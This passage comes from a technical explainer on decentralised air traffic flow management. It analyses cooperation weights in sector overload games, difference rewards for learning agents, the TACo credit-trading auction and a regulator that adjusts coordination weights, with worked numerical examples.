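The sectors removed about 47% of the overload with $\lambda = 0$ and all of it with $\lambda = 0.000001$. When Im and colleagues lowered the capacity to 7, no method consistently found a schedule without overload. The sectors then removed 76.8% of the overload at $\lambda = 0.000001$ and 78.3% at $\lambda = 1$, while a central solver that could change every flight removed 60%.

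The central solver could have chosen any schedule that the sectors reached, so it lost that last comparison because it searched badly, not because central planning is worse. It used the same genetic algorithm as the sectors, on a much larger problem. Im and colleagues warned against judging central methods by this result, and noted that modern integer programming (an exact way of optimising whole-number choices) finds overload-free schedules for the Brest data within seconds.

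The current version of the paper uses a month of Brest traffic and a proper central optimiser. The results look rather different.

| Method | Overload removed, capacity 10 | Overload removed, capacity 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors, $\lambda = 0$ | about 71% | 51% |
| Sectors, $\lambda > 0$ | 99.0–99.3% | about 80% |
| First come, first served | 98% | 78% |
| Central optimiser | 100% | 88% |

As in the first test, a small weight makes a large difference. But the central optimiser now does better than the sectors, which leave about 1.7 times as much overload at capacity 7. More surprisingly, a simple first-come, first-served queue does nearly as well as the game. It removed only 2.5% of the overload in the one-day test, so that version of the baseline was presumably poor. The queue is a central procedure, so the main reason to prefer the game is that it leaves decisions with the sectors. Removing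 more overload is a much weaker reason.

The game does produce shorter delays than first come, first served. At capacity 7, the average flight waited 2.5 minutes with a positive weight, compared with 3.7 minutes under first come, first served. The lower figure depends on a refinement step. Sectors are not penalised for delay, so they initially held the average flight for about 14 minutes and almost a third of all flights for the full half hour. The refinement step cut these delays, after which about 84% of flights left on time. With $\lambda = 0$, the average delay after the same step was only 1.5 minutes, so the extra cooperation added about a minute per flight, which would fall on airlines that have no say in the game.

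Removing overload may not make controllers' work easier. Im and colleagues checked the schedules with simplified dynamic density, a measure of traffic complexity. Its daily average rose by only 0.13% with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.24% with the central optimiser. They point out that a schedule can respect every capacity limit and still keep a sector nearly full for a long time. The measure is a rough guide here because its weights come from American airspace.

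Computing time is a weaker argument for decentralising than it may seem. Each sector did up to a hundred times less computation than the central optimiser, but sectors that move in turn have to wait for one another, so the time to a finished plan depends on the total. Im and colleagues report that the total was also well below the central optimiser's. For a region the size of Brest, though, the calculation can take seconds, so shortening it brings little benefit. The saving could matter more at continental scale. Im and colleagues also ran the game on European traffic with up to 10,000 flights, grouping the sectors by country into twelve agents.

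### Why a weight of one millionth is enough

A sector that counts only its own congestion stops adjusting traffic once its overload is gone, even if it could relieve a neighbour at no disadvantage to itself. Giving any positive weight to the neighbour's congestion is enough to make the sector provide that relief.

Im and colleagues prove how small the weight must be for a sector to put itself first. Let $W_i$ be the total time that sector $i$'s flights spend in other sectors. The sector never accepts a rise in its own overload if

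$$\lambda < \frac{\Delta\tau}{\max_i W_i}.$$

Overload is counted in whole aircraft-minutes, so the smallest rise in a sector's own overload is $\Delta\tau$. By rescheduling its flights, the sector can relieve the others by at most the $W_i$ minutes that those flights spend there. With a weight of one millionth, a sector's flights would have to spend a million minutes in other sectors before relieving them could outweigh one extra aircraft-minute of its own overload. Even if one sector scheduled all 1,247 flights, a million minutes would be about 800 per flight. The weight therefore only breaks ties, so the sector picks, from the schedules that are best for itself, the one that is best for the others.

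A conflict of interest needs a much larger weight. Suppose a change raises a sector's own overload by $c$ and lowers the others' by $s$. The sector's cost changes by $c - \lambda s$, so it will make the change only if

$$\lambda > \frac{c}{s}.$$

A sector will accept a change that makes it worse off by 1 unit and others better off by 3 only if it gives their congestion a weight above 1/3. In the hold-or-release game, holding makes a centre worse off by 1 and the other centre better off by 2, so the weight must exceed 1/2. With a weight of one millionth, the benefit to others would have to be more than a million times the sector's loss.

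It is hard to tell from the Brest results whether such conflicts are rare. Raising the weight from one millionth to 1 made little difference, but the no-new-overload rule lets a sector take on overload for a neighbour's sake only in minutes when it is already overloaded, which ruled out most sacrifices whatever the weight. At $\lambda = 1$ all the sectors have the same objective, so the remaining gap to the central optimiser must come from how they revise their plans, not from selfishness. They change plans one sector at a time, under a rule that blocks some good changes, and they may also miss improvements in their own search.

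The model also makes ties more common than they would be in practice, because a sector's choices depend only on overload. A real centre might prefer not to delay a flight, for example because it would have to explain the delay to the airline. Suppose it considers one delay as bad as 0.01 aircraft-minutes of overload, and the delay would save a neighbour 5 aircraft-minutes. The weight it gives to the neighbour's overload must then exceed 0.002 for it to delay the flight. That weight is still very small, but it is 2,000 times the one that worked in the simulation.

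### Who would hold the sectors to it

Im and colleagues treat the weight as a description of how cooperative the sectors are and the rule as a regulation, but do not say who would enforce either. Somebody would have to set the order of turns, keep a common picture of the traffic and reject changes that break the rule. The American Command Center has the authority to do this, but Europe's Network Manager would need the centres to agree. Im and colleagues mention Asian airspace as a place where central flow management is not feasible, and an enforcer would also be hardest to find there.

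The rule is at least easy to check, because anyone with the flight plans can work out whether a change creates a new overload. A weight is harder to check because it is a preference, which nobody can observe directly. A centre that refuses to help a neighbour can always say that every alternative was worse for itself, and outsiders who do not know its private costs cannot show otherwise.

When the weights are small, a regulator could get round this by making the tie-break mandatory. Among schedules that are equally good for its own sectors, each centre would have to choose the one that causes the least overload elsewhere. Centres would have little reason to disobey, because obeying would barely affect their own sectors.

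Larger weights, however, require a centre to accept more overload in its own airspace. Because the centre is responsible for safety there, it has good reason to refuse, and a promise alone to help would be as fragile as in the hold-or-release game. In the negotiation framework with a regulator, the coordination factor broadcast by the regulator serves a similar purpose to the weight.

### Rewards for software that learns

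If the agents are computer programs, their designer can write concern for others directly into their goals. One way is to reward every program with the score of the whole system, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, but this works badly for programs that learn by trial and error, because each program's own contribution is hard to identify from a shared score. *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (2026) gives the example of traffic lights along a congested road. A light that clears its own queue may cause a jam further on, but its local observations don't show whether the jam resulted from its own action or another light's.

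Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Regulating Air Traffic Flow with Coupled Agents*, tested a solution called the difference reward. It is the system score with the agent's action, minus the score with that action replaced by a fixed default:

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z - z_i + c_i).$$

Here $G$ is the system score, $z$ is the state of the system including every agent's actions, $z_i$ is agent $i$'s part in it and $c_i$ is the default. The default often amounts to removing the agent, in which case $D_i$ measures what the agent's presence adds to $G$.

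Suppose one agent's decision to hold a flight raises the system score by 2, while the other agents' experiments in the same round lower it by 20. An agent trained only on the system score registers a fall of 18 and wrongly learns to avoid holding. The difference reward compares the round's score with what it would have been without the agent's decision. The other agents' experiments affect both scores equally, so they cancel, and the agent receives a reward of 2.

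The second term does not depend on agent $i$'s action, so changing that action changes $D_i$ and $G$ by the same amount. This makes the system score $G$ an exact potential for the game, where a higher score is better. Difference rewards therefore have the same equilibria as the shared score, including poor ones that no single agent can improve. Agents learn faster with difference rewards, but the sectors in the overload game do not need this help because they calculate the effect of each change from the flight plans.

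Agogino and Tumer placed 40 agents at fixes, the points on the ground that flight plans are built around, and ran them in FACET, a NASA traffic simulator. The main scenario had 300 aircraft and two areas of congestion. In separate experiments, the agents set the spacing between aircraft, held flights on the ground or rerouted them. The system score combined delay with a penalty that grew exponentially as a sector exceeded its capacity. Over 30 runs, agents given difference rewards did considerably better than agents given the system score. The gap was especially wide for ground delays, where the effect of one agent's order depends heavily on what the others choose. If they all choose the same delay, the same congestion happens later.

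Getting the second term right was harder when several agents controlled the same aircraft. Suppose three agents along a route each divert half of the flights that reach them. Only an eighth of the traffic is left, so a fourth agent that diverts half of the remainder affects about 6% of the original flights, but it would estimate 50% if it assumed that it acted alone. Rewards that took these overlaps into account improved performance by up to 20% over rewards that ignored them. But the number of combinations grows quickly (five agents with three options each have 243), and in one difficult rerouting scenario, agents that had to estimate the combinations' effects did no better than agents that ignored them.

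Later work made the method faster. *Addressing Hard Constraints in the Air Traffic Problem* (Curran and Tumer, 2013) combined difference rewards with strict limits and divided the agents into groups. This approach ran up to 1,000 times faster than enforcing the limits alone, and performed up to 30% better than a greedy schedule. Singh, Kumar and Lau calculated difference rewards for large numbers of similar agents from aggregate information, and got better solutions than earlier methods in a simulated air traffic task.

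Researchers still use difference rewards, but mostly for problems other than air traffic management. *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies them to drones that pursue intruding drones, and *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) applies them to firefighting. Recent studies in which aircraft learn how to behave in traffic tend to rely on local penalties. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025) simulates air taxis that each lose reward when others crowd their altitude, with no shared score. In *Decentralized autonomous traffic management through corridor networks* (2026), Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan train aircraft to share narrow corridors using only what they can see of nearby traffic, with a penalty for getting too close.

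Local penalties can work reasonably well for spacing because an aircraft that moves away from another for its own sake helps the other just as much. However, a centre can overload its neighbour's airspace while its own stays empty, so a penalty for local congestion would leave it at $\lambda = 0$.

The closest recent parallel to the cooperation weight comes from road traffic. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a simulation of ten self-driving cars in the road network of Saint-Arnoult, a French town. The cars learned routes with a reward based either on their own travel time alone or on that time plus the delay they caused to others, given a weight of 0.3. With the second reward, average travel time fell both for the ten cars and for traffic as a whole, and six of the ten cars had shorter journeys. This was one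 short training experiment. The other four cars did not gain, so their owners would have had no selfish reason to choose the second reward.

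## Reaching one decision by trading credits

In principle, the six cars that gained in the Saint-Arnoult simulation could have paid the other four to cooperate. *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure based on such payments, the trading auction for consensus (TACo). It is for agents who must agree on one plan but prefer different ones. The agents promise one another credits, which are tradable tokens such as carbon emission credits, until they agree.

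### Several stable plans

Suppose aircraft A and B are both due at noon at a waypoint, a fixed position where their routes merge, and must pass it two minutes apart. If B keeps to its time, A can do no better than to pass two minutes later, and the same is true of B if A keeps to its time. Each aircraft prefers the other to move. Let the penalty for a shift be the square of its length in minutes, multiplied by an urgency factor of 1 for A and 3 for B. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, even though the system-wide penalty is 4 if A moves and 12 if B moves.

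Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. If both aircraft move to 12:02, they conflict again, and if both then move back, they are where they started. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) warns that agents that keep responding to one another in this way may never settle on an equilibrium.

One solution is a convention. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how people who cannot talk to each other often choose a focal point, an option that stands out. Another is to calculate which equilibrium the agents ought to reach. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten did this with a tracing procedure. It starts from a shared guess about what everyone will do, then follows the equilibria of a series of intermediate games to an equilibrium of the real game.

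Such criteria can select different options. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (Dong and Zhang, 2026) studies a variant of tracing for games in which players gain only if they all choose the same option. With two players, the variant selects the option with the largest sum of the square roots of the two payoffs. Suppose one option pays the players 16 and 1, and another pays 7 to each. The first has the larger total, 17 against 14, but the variant selects the second, whose square roots sum to about 5.3 against 5. Risk dominance, a standard criterion that in this game compares the products of the payoffs, also selects the second, by 49 to 16.

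Bargaining theory supplies more rules. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) considers two travellers who both save time by cooperating but disagree about how. They could draw lots, choose the plan with the largest product of their savings (the Nash solution), or choose the plan that makes the smaller saving as large as possible (the egalitarian solution). The last two rules require somebody to know what each traveller saves. A mediator could also select a plan by sending the agents private recommendations. Im and colleagues designed TACo for agents who have no mediator, do not bargain one to one and keep their valuations private.

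### The rules of the auction

There are $n$ agents and a list of $m$ options. Option $j$ has a cost of $C_{ij}$ to agent $i$, who values each credit at $b_i$, in the same units as the cost. If option $j$ wins, agent $i$ will receive $O_{ij}$ credits and pay $P_{ij}$. The agent's profit from that option is therefore

$$V_{ij} = b_i\,(O_{ij} - P_{ij}) - C_{ij}.$$

All promises start at zero, and the negotiation runs as follows:

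1. The agents take turns in a fixed order. On its turn, an agent chooses the option that currently gives it the highest profit and broadcasts this choice.
2. Everyone updates the promises for that option. The chooser's payment rises by $nd$, and every agent's receipts, including the chooser's, rise by $d$. The number $d$ is the trading unit. In effect, the chooser promises $d$ credits to each of the other $n-1$ agents if its option wins.
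3. The agents watch for a cycle, which occurs when all the net promises are the same as at some earlier point and the same agent is next to choose. Since the agents follow fixed rules, they would then repeat the same choices for ever.
4. When they detect a cycle, they multiply the trading unit by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. They also check the options that agents chose during the cycle. If the profits from these options differ by less than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for every agent, the negotiation ends. Otherwise it continues with the smaller trading unit.
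5. At the end, the agents adopt the option that occurs most often among their latest choices. They pay the credits promised for that option, and all other promises lapse.

The agents never state their costs or what a credit is worth to them, but their choices do reveal something about both.

### Two agents and two options

In an example from Im and colleagues, option 1 has a cost of 10 for agent 1 and 7 for agent 2, while option 2 has costs of 4 and 9, so agent 1 prefers option 2 and agent 2 prefers option 1. Option 2 has the lower system cost, 13 against 17. Agent 1 values a credit at 0.8 and agent 2 at 1.2, and the trading unit is one credit. The table shows each agent's cost before each choice, adjusted for the credits promised so far. This adjusted cost is the negative of the agent's profit.

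| Step | Agent 1's cost: option 1, option 2 | Agent 2's cost: option 1, option 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 4 | 7, 9 | Agent 1 chooses option 2 |
| 2 | 10, 4.8 | 7, 7.8 | Agent 2 chooses option 1 |
| 3 | 9.2, 4.8 | 8.2, 7.8 | Agent 1 chooses option 2 |
| 4 | 9.2, 5.6 | 8.2, 6.6 | Agent 2 chooses option 2 |
| 5 | 9.2, 4.8 | 8.2, 7.8 | Same position as step 3 |

At step 1, agent 1 promises agent 2 a credit if option 2 wins. Agent 2 is not persuaded and promises agent 1 a credit if option 1 wins. Agent 1 then promises a second credit for option 2, and agent 2 chooses that option. This choice also promises agent 1 a credit if option 2 wins, which cancels one of the two that agent 1 had promised. The position at step 5 is therefore the same as at step 3, with agent 1 to choose again. The negotiation ends because both agents chose option 2 in between.

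Agent 1 pays one credit and has a final cost of 4.8. Agent 2 receives that credit and has a final cost of 7.8, which is worse than the 7 it would have had under option 1 without any payments. It ends up preferring option 2 only because its own promise at step 2 raised its cost for option 1 to 8.2. In their later paper on oversight, Im and colleagues describe a TACo outcome as "unilaterally acceptable" to all agents. This means that each agent finds the outcome acceptable given the credits promised during the negotiation, though it may be worse off than it could have been without negotiating.

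The order of play can change the division of costs. If agent 2 starts, it promises a credit for option 1, agent 1 promises one for option 2, and agent 2 accepts. Accepting cancels the only credit agent 2 was going to receive and returns the promises to what they were after its first turn, so the negotiation ends. Option 2 wins again, but agent 1 pays nothing and agent 2 bears the full cost of 9. At the final prices, agent 2 would prefer option 1, since that would cost it 8.2.

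A smaller trading unit would nearly remove this effect. With a unit of 0.01 credits, agent 2's final cost is about 8 whoever starts, but the negotiation takes about 170 steps instead of three or four.

### Why the trading ends

The proof that TACo terminates begins with the sum of one agent's profits over all the options. On its own turn, agent $i$ promises away $n-1$ units, which lowers the sum by $(n-1)db_i$. It receives a promise of one unit on each of the other $n-1$ turns, so the sum is unchanged after a full round.

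An agent's choice lowers only the profit of its best option. That profit is never below the agent's average, so the agent cannot push any of its profits down without limit. Because the sum is fixed, no profit can rise without limit either. The profits change in steps of $db_i$, so there are finitely many possible positions, and the agents must eventually repeat one.

In a cycle, all agents choose each option equally often. To see why, let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the number of times that agent $i$ chooses option $j$ during the cycle. The net promises can return to their earlier values only if the agent's extra payments for that option equal its extra receipts:

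$$nd\,\Delta_{ij} = d\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta_{kj}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every agent, so $\Delta_{ij}$ must be too. If the cycle contains only one option, the agents have all chosen it and so agree. If it contains several, they are all alternating among the same ones. Im and colleagues prove that an agent's profits from these options then differ by at most $(m+1)(n-1)\,d\,b_{\max}$, where $b_{\max}$ is the highest value that any agent places on a credit. Each cycle reduces $d$, so this difference eventually falls below the tolerance, leaving the agents nearly indifferent to which of the remaining options wins.

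The paper also gives an upper limit on the number of steps:

$$\left\lceil \log_\gamma \frac{\varepsilon}{(m+1)(n-1)\,d_0\,b_{\max}} \right\rceil \cdot n \cdot \bigl((m+1)(n-1)\bigr)^{nm},$$

where $d_0$ is the initial trading unit. Four aircraft can pass a waypoint in 24 orders, so $n = 4$ and $m = 24$, and the last factor is 75<sup>96</sup>, or about 10<sup>180</sup>. At one step per second, that would take unimaginably longer than the age of the universe. The limit has no practical use for planning a negotiation.

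The formula for the maximum number of steps also appears to be wrong in some cases, because it leaves out how far apart the agents' costs are at the start. Suppose two agents each prefer a different option by 6,000, both value a credit at 1, and the trading unit is 1. Each turn adds one credit to the promises, so neither agent gives in for about 6,000 steps. With a tolerance of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula gives a maximum of only 5,346 steps. The proof counts the positions possible within a cycle but not the steps needed to reach the cycle. The negotiation still ends, but anyone who needs a deadline has to rely on observed step counts or impose a cut-off.

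### Four aircraft at a waypoint

Im and colleagues tested TACo on the waypoint problem with four aircraft. Each aircraft had an estimated arrival time and an urgency factor, and its cost was the urgency factor times the square of its shift in arrival time. They ran 1,000 trials with random arrival times, urgency factors and credit values. In each trial, they computed 24 equilibria, one for each order of arrival, and the aircraft negotiated over which to choose.

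TACo was compared with four other ways to choose an order. Under voting, each aircraft names its favourite order, the most popular one wins, and ties are broken at random. Under a random dictator, one aircraft chosen at random decides for all of them. A utilitarian coordinator picks the order with the lowest system cost, and an egalitarian coordinator picks the fairest one.

TACo's median optimality gap, as a percentage of the lowest possible system cost, was 0%. It found the best order in at least three quarters of the trials, and its largest gap was 20.3%. Its gap was generally smaller than those of the other methods, except for the utilitarian coordinator, whose gap is zero by definition. TACo also had the lowest median Gini index of the five methods, at 0.181 (the maximum with four agents is 0.75).

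TACo can score better on fairness than even the egalitarian coordinator, partly because the Gini index counts the credits its agents exchange as well as the order they choose. In the two-agent example, option 2 alone gives costs of 4 and 9 and a Gini index of 0.19. The one-credit payment changes the costs to 4.8 and 7.8 and lowers the index to 0.12. The other four methods included no payments, so a more even comparison would let the egalitarian coordinator transfer credits too. However, when the orders differed little in cost, trading increased the inequality between aircraft, and Im and colleagues suggest taking the size of the costs into account when choosing the trading unit.

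Voting is also a rather weak baseline here. Four aircraft choosing among 24 orders can easily name four different favourites, and breaking that tie at random lets one randomly chosen aircraft decide for all four. The later paper on oversight acknowledges that TACo is not guaranteed to do better than voting, although it often does.

The utilitarian coordinator is a stronger alternative to TACo than the paper suggests. In the scenario, aircraft broadcast their arrival times and urgency factors, so each could work out the order with the lowest system cost. They could agree in advance to follow that order instead of negotiating. The case for TACo is that aircraft might not comply with such a rule, or might exaggerate their urgency. The experiment tests neither possibility, because the simulated aircraft do not lie.

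Negotiating takes time, whereas the other methods decide at once. TACo needed a median of 53 steps and at most 380. The paper assumes that aircraft broadcast one choice per second, so negotiating would take just under a minute in a typical case and more than six minutes in the worst case. An aircraft flying at 450 km/h would cover about 7 km in the typical case and 48 km in the worst, so the negotiation would have to begin well before the waypoint.

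Stopping a TACo negotiation early makes the outcome worse and less equal. When Im and colleagues stopped it at the fifth step, after each aircraft had had one chance to state a preference, the median optimality gap rose from 0% to 182.7% and the median Gini index from 0.181 to 0.449. They consider interruption acceptable where a quick decision matters more than a good one. A designer who expects to interrupt TACo often would probably do better with a simpler rule from the start.

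### What a credit is worth

TACo's decision depends on how many credits each agent would give up for its preferred option, and no step minimises the system cost. In the two-agent example, agent 1 prefers option 2 by 6 units of cost and values a credit at 0.8 units, so its preference is worth 7.5 credits. Agent 2 prefers option 1 by 2 units, or about 1.7 credits, so it gives in first and option 2 wins. If agent 1 valued a credit at 4 units instead, its preference would be worth only 1.5 credits. Option 1 would then win, although its system cost is 17, compared with 13 for option 2.

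With two agents, two options and a small trading unit, TACo picks the option with the lowest total cost in credits, $\sum_i C_{ij}/b_i$. This option also has the lowest system cost if both agents value credits equally, but may not if their valuations differ widely. An agent that places little value on credits, perhaps because it has plenty of them, gets its preferred option more often. The median gap of 0% in the experiment depends on the range from which Im and colleagues drew the credit values, and a wider range could produce a larger gap.

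Credits must also be useful to the agents after the negotiation. Otherwise, a promise of credits would not persuade anyone. Agents with opposed preferences would repeat their first choices, the promises would grow, and the negotiation would never end. Emission credits already have value elsewhere, but a regulator who issued special tokens would have to give them value.

*Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a scheme in which airlines trade airport slots. Airlines carry unspent credits over to later time blocks, so a credit is worth what the airline expects it to buy then. An airline that releases capacity this hour can outbid others in the next. A credit's value therefore changes with the airline's balance and forecasts, whereas in TACo it stays constant throughout the negotiation.

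### Looking more than one step ahead

On every turn, each agent in TACo chooses whatever looks best for itself at the current prices, without considering how the others will respond. An agent that did consider their responses could do better by pretending to be stubborn.

In the earlier example where agent 1 starts, agent 2 is ready to accept option 2 at step 4. It could instead keep choosing option 1 for a few more turns to extract a higher payment, while agent 1 follows the rules.

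| Extra turns agent 2 holds out | Winning option | Payment | Agent 1's final cost | Agent 2's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Agent 1 pays 1 credit | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 2 | Agent 1 pays 2 credits | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 2 | Agent 1 pays 3 credits | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 1 | Agent 2 pays 3 credits | 7.6 | 10.6 |

Agent 2 lowers its cost from 7.8 to 5.4 by holding out for two turns, which is less than the 7 its favourite option would have cost without payments. If it holds out for one more turn, the promises for option 1 become so large that agent 1 accepts that option, and agent 2 has to pay. Both agents are then worse off than if agent 2 had given in at step 4, and the system cost rises from 13 to 17.

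To stop in time, agent 2 needs a good estimate of agent 1's limit. In the waypoint scenario, it would know agent 1's costs and only have to guess the value of a credit. Repeated negotiations would make the guess easier, because an agent reveals its limit when it gives in. In the honest version of the example, anyone watching can infer that agent 2's preference for option 1 is worth between one and three credits.

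If agent 1 holds out as well, the promises grow every round and no position recurs. The proof that TACo ends assumes that agents always choose the option with the highest current profit, so it does not cover two agents that both hold out. Im and colleagues' rules even allow an agent to promise more credits than it owns. A deadline would stop the bidding but also give agents a new reason to hold out until the last moment.

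Nobody has measured how much real airlines or control centres would gain from such tactics in TACo. The closest evidence comes from other proposals for trading landing slots. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Reallocation Mechanisms for Airport Landing Slots* (Baek and Balakrishnan, 2019) simulated strategic airlines using historical flight data. In one scheme, an airline offers to delay one of its flights in exchange for moving up another. A simple rule for choosing its offers gave an airline more than 70% of the savings possible with the best strategy, so an airline may not need sophisticated calculations to profit from strategic behaviour. Such behaviour did not necessarily harm everyone else, since total savings could rise when all airlines used the simple rule.

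Better rules cannot fully solve the problem. Kim, Su and colleagues prove that no credit scheme for exchanging slots can always be efficient, reward honesty, leave no participant worse off and avoid diluting the credits of agents who do not trade. Deciding whether two airlines should swap slots is also a choice between two options, so the proof limits TACo wherever agents can refuse the outcome. TACo creates no credits, because every credit one agent pays goes to another, but the example shows that it does not always reward honest choices.

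### A list that somebody has to write

TACo also needs a complete list of options before it starts. This is easy for four aircraft, which have only 24 possible orders. With 30 flights and five routes for each, there are far too many combinations for agents to compare one by one. Kim, Su and colleagues consider TACo computationally infeasible for reallocating slots because it is designed for a common decision, so every possible division of the slots would have to be a separate option.

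The agents therefore have to negotiate over a shortlist, and whoever writes it has much influence. Credits can compensate agents who dislike the chosen plan, but they cannot reduce congestion common to every plan on the list. That is why Im and colleagues later added a regulator whose signals change which plans the control centres propose.

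## Adding a regulator to the negotiation

In *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight*, Im and colleagues have control centres negotiate in rounds and make new proposals each time, so better plans can be added to the list. After each round, a regulator checks whether every centre can afford the credits it has promised. If one cannot, the agreement lapses, and the regulator tells all the centres to give that centre's congestion more weight in their next proposals.

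### The four stages of a round

A round begins with proposals. Each centre $i$ proposes a complete plan $o$, which fixes the route of every flight and gives the centre a congestion cost of $J_i(o)$. The regulator has already broadcast the coordination factor $w = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$, which contains one weight for each centre. Centre $i$ has to look for the plan with the lowest effective cost:

$$J_i^{w}(o) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Bigl(J_i(o) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j J_j(o)\Bigr), \qquad \alpha = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j.$$

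All the weights are zero in the first round, so each centre proposes the plan that is best for itself. As the weights grow, each centre's effective cost becomes a mixture of its own congestion and that of other centres. Dividing this cost by $\alpha$ makes it a weighted average.

The centres then use TACo to choose one of the proposed plans. The new element is a formula for what a credit is worth to centre $i$:

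$$b_i = \frac{1}{\kappa R_i}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the centre's reserve, the number of credits it holds, and $\kappa$ is the tax parameter, which the regulator sets. In the paper's proofs, the centres still use the effective cost when they bargain, rather than their own costs.

In the third stage, the regulator compares each centre's net payment $e_i$ (the credits it would pay minus those it would receive) with its reserve. The shortfall is the excess, as a fraction of the reserve:

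$$s_i = \frac{\max(0,\; e_i - R_i)}{R_i}.$$

If no centre has a shortfall, the centres adopt the plan and the process ends. Otherwise they cannot settle the payments, and the regulator updates the coordination factor for another round:

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i + \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j} s_j}.$$

Each failed round therefore adds one unit of weight in total, divided among the centres that ran short. No centre's weight ever falls.

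The idea behind the update is that a centre promises many credits when the other plans on the list would badly congest its airspace. If it runs out of credits, the other centres have probably neglected its congestion in their proposals. Once they take that congestion into account, their proposals should suit it better, and it should have less reason to offer credits for a different plan.

### One round with three centres

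Suppose three centres hold 4, 10 and 10 credits. They agree on a plan under which centre 1 would pay 6 credits, centre 2 would pay 1 and centre 3 would receive 7.

| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | Centre 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Net payment | 6 | 1 | −7 |
| Shortfall | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight after the round | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Effective cost in the next round | $J_1$ | $(J_1 + J_2)/2$ | $(J_1 + J_3)/2$ |

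Only centre 1 falls short, so it gets the whole unit of weight, giving $w = (1, 0, 0)$. In the next round, centres 2 and 3 give centre 1's congestion the same weight as their own. Centre 1 still considers only itself, because the extra weight applies to a cost it was already counting in full.

This is more selective than the cooperation weight in the sector overload game, where each sector counted all the others equally. Centre 2 now behaves as if $\lambda$ were 1 for centre 1 and 0 for centre 3. It would propose a plan that raised its own congestion by 3 and lowered centre 1's by 5, even if the plan raised centre 3's by 10. The next round can therefore produce a plan that is worse for traffic as a whole. If that plan left centre 3 short of credits, the regulator would correct the imbalance by raising centre 3's weight.

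The size of the shortfall makes no difference when only one centre runs short. Centre 1 would have gained the same weight whether it had overspent by half a credit or 20 credits. If centre 2 had also run short, by 20% of its reserve, centre 1 would have received 5/7 of the unit and centre 2 the other 2/7.

### A tax that collects nothing

Im and colleagues compare the regulator's use of $\kappa$ to taxation, but the regulator collects nothing, because every credit that one centre pays goes to another. Devaluation would be a closer comparison, since raising $\kappa$ makes each credit worth less.

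A centre's whole reserve is worth

$$R_i \cdot \frac{1}{\kappa R_i} = \frac{1}{\kappa}$$

to it, however many credits it holds. A centre stays within its reserve only if the credits it pays are worth no more than $1/\kappa$ to it, so $\kappa$ sets a limit on the value that a centre can pay away. With $\kappa = 0.05$, the limit is 20 units of congestion cost. In the three-centre example, a credit is then worth 5 units to centre 1 and 2 units to each of the others. The six credits that centre 1 promised are worth 30 units to it, which is over the limit.

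If the regulator doubles $\kappa$ to 0.1, every credit loses half its value and the limit falls to 10. The centres still disagree about the plans as much as before, so they need roughly twice as many credits to reach an agreement, and more rounds end with a shortfall. The regulator uses $\kappa$ to control how easily an agreement fails, and therefore how often the coordination factor applies.

The size of a reserve matters, even though every reserve is worth $1/\kappa$ to its owner, because the centre that receives a credit values it according to its own reserve. With $\kappa = 0.05$, compensating centre 3 for 10 units of extra congestion takes five credits. Centre 2 has enough credits to do this, and the five are worth 10 units to it. Centre 1 has only four credits, and five would be worth 25 units to it. Centre 2 could compensate centre 1 for 10 units of congestion with only two credits,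 which are worth 4 units to centre 2.

A centre with a small reserve is therefore less able to persuade the others, but it also runs short more often and so gains more weight in later proposals. Im and colleagues recognise that uneven reserves can push the coordination factor away from equal treatment. They describe the credits as regulatory tokens that do not reflect a participant's size or market power. They leave the design of reserves that change over time to future work. Whoever hands out the credits would have considerable influence over the result.

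The formula for $b_i$ has the same form as the price formula on Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange holds reserves of two coins, and without fees the price of one coin is the reserve of the other divided by its own reserve (Angeris, Kao and colleagues, 2019, *An analysis of Uniswap markets*). In the negotiation, $R_i$ is the reserve of credits and the constant $1/\kappa$ replaces the second reserve. On Uniswap, a coin becomes more expensive as traders buy it, and no trade can empty the reserve. Credits in TACo do not change in value like this, so a centre with four credits can promise a fifth and a sixth as readily as the first.

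The formula also assumes that a regulator can decide what a credit is worth to a centre. To double $\kappa$, a regulator would have to halve what a credit could buy after the negotiation, and the centres would have to believe the change would last.

### What the centres share, and what they must obey

Centre 2 cannot minimise $(J_1 + J_2)/2$ unless it can work out how much congestion a plan would cause in centre 1's airspace. Im and colleagues assume that the centres share the necessary operational data or that the regulator can compute the costs. In their test, the cost is a measure of traffic complexity calculated from shared traffic data rather than reported by each centre. This prevents a centre from exaggerating its congestion, but the measure omits anything the traffic data do not show, such as a temporary shortage of experienced controllers.

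No centre has to announce the value of a credit, but the regulator can calculate $b_i$ for every centre because it sets $\kappa$ and needs to know each reserve to measure the shortfalls. So the formula can at most keep the value private from other centres.

Im and colleagues acknowledge that repeated rounds can leak information. An invented case shows how much. Centres 1 and 2 run short in two rounds, with net payments of 6 and 12 credits in the first and 5 and 12 in the second. All the centres can see these payments. The changes in the coordination factor also tell them that centre 1's shortfall was 2.5 times centre 2's in the first round and 1.25 times in the second. This gives two equations for the two unknown reserves:

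$$\frac{6}{R_1} - 1 = 2.5\left(\frac{12}{R_2} - 1\right), \qquad \frac{5}{R_1} - 1 = 1.25\left(\frac{12}{R_2} - 1\right).$$

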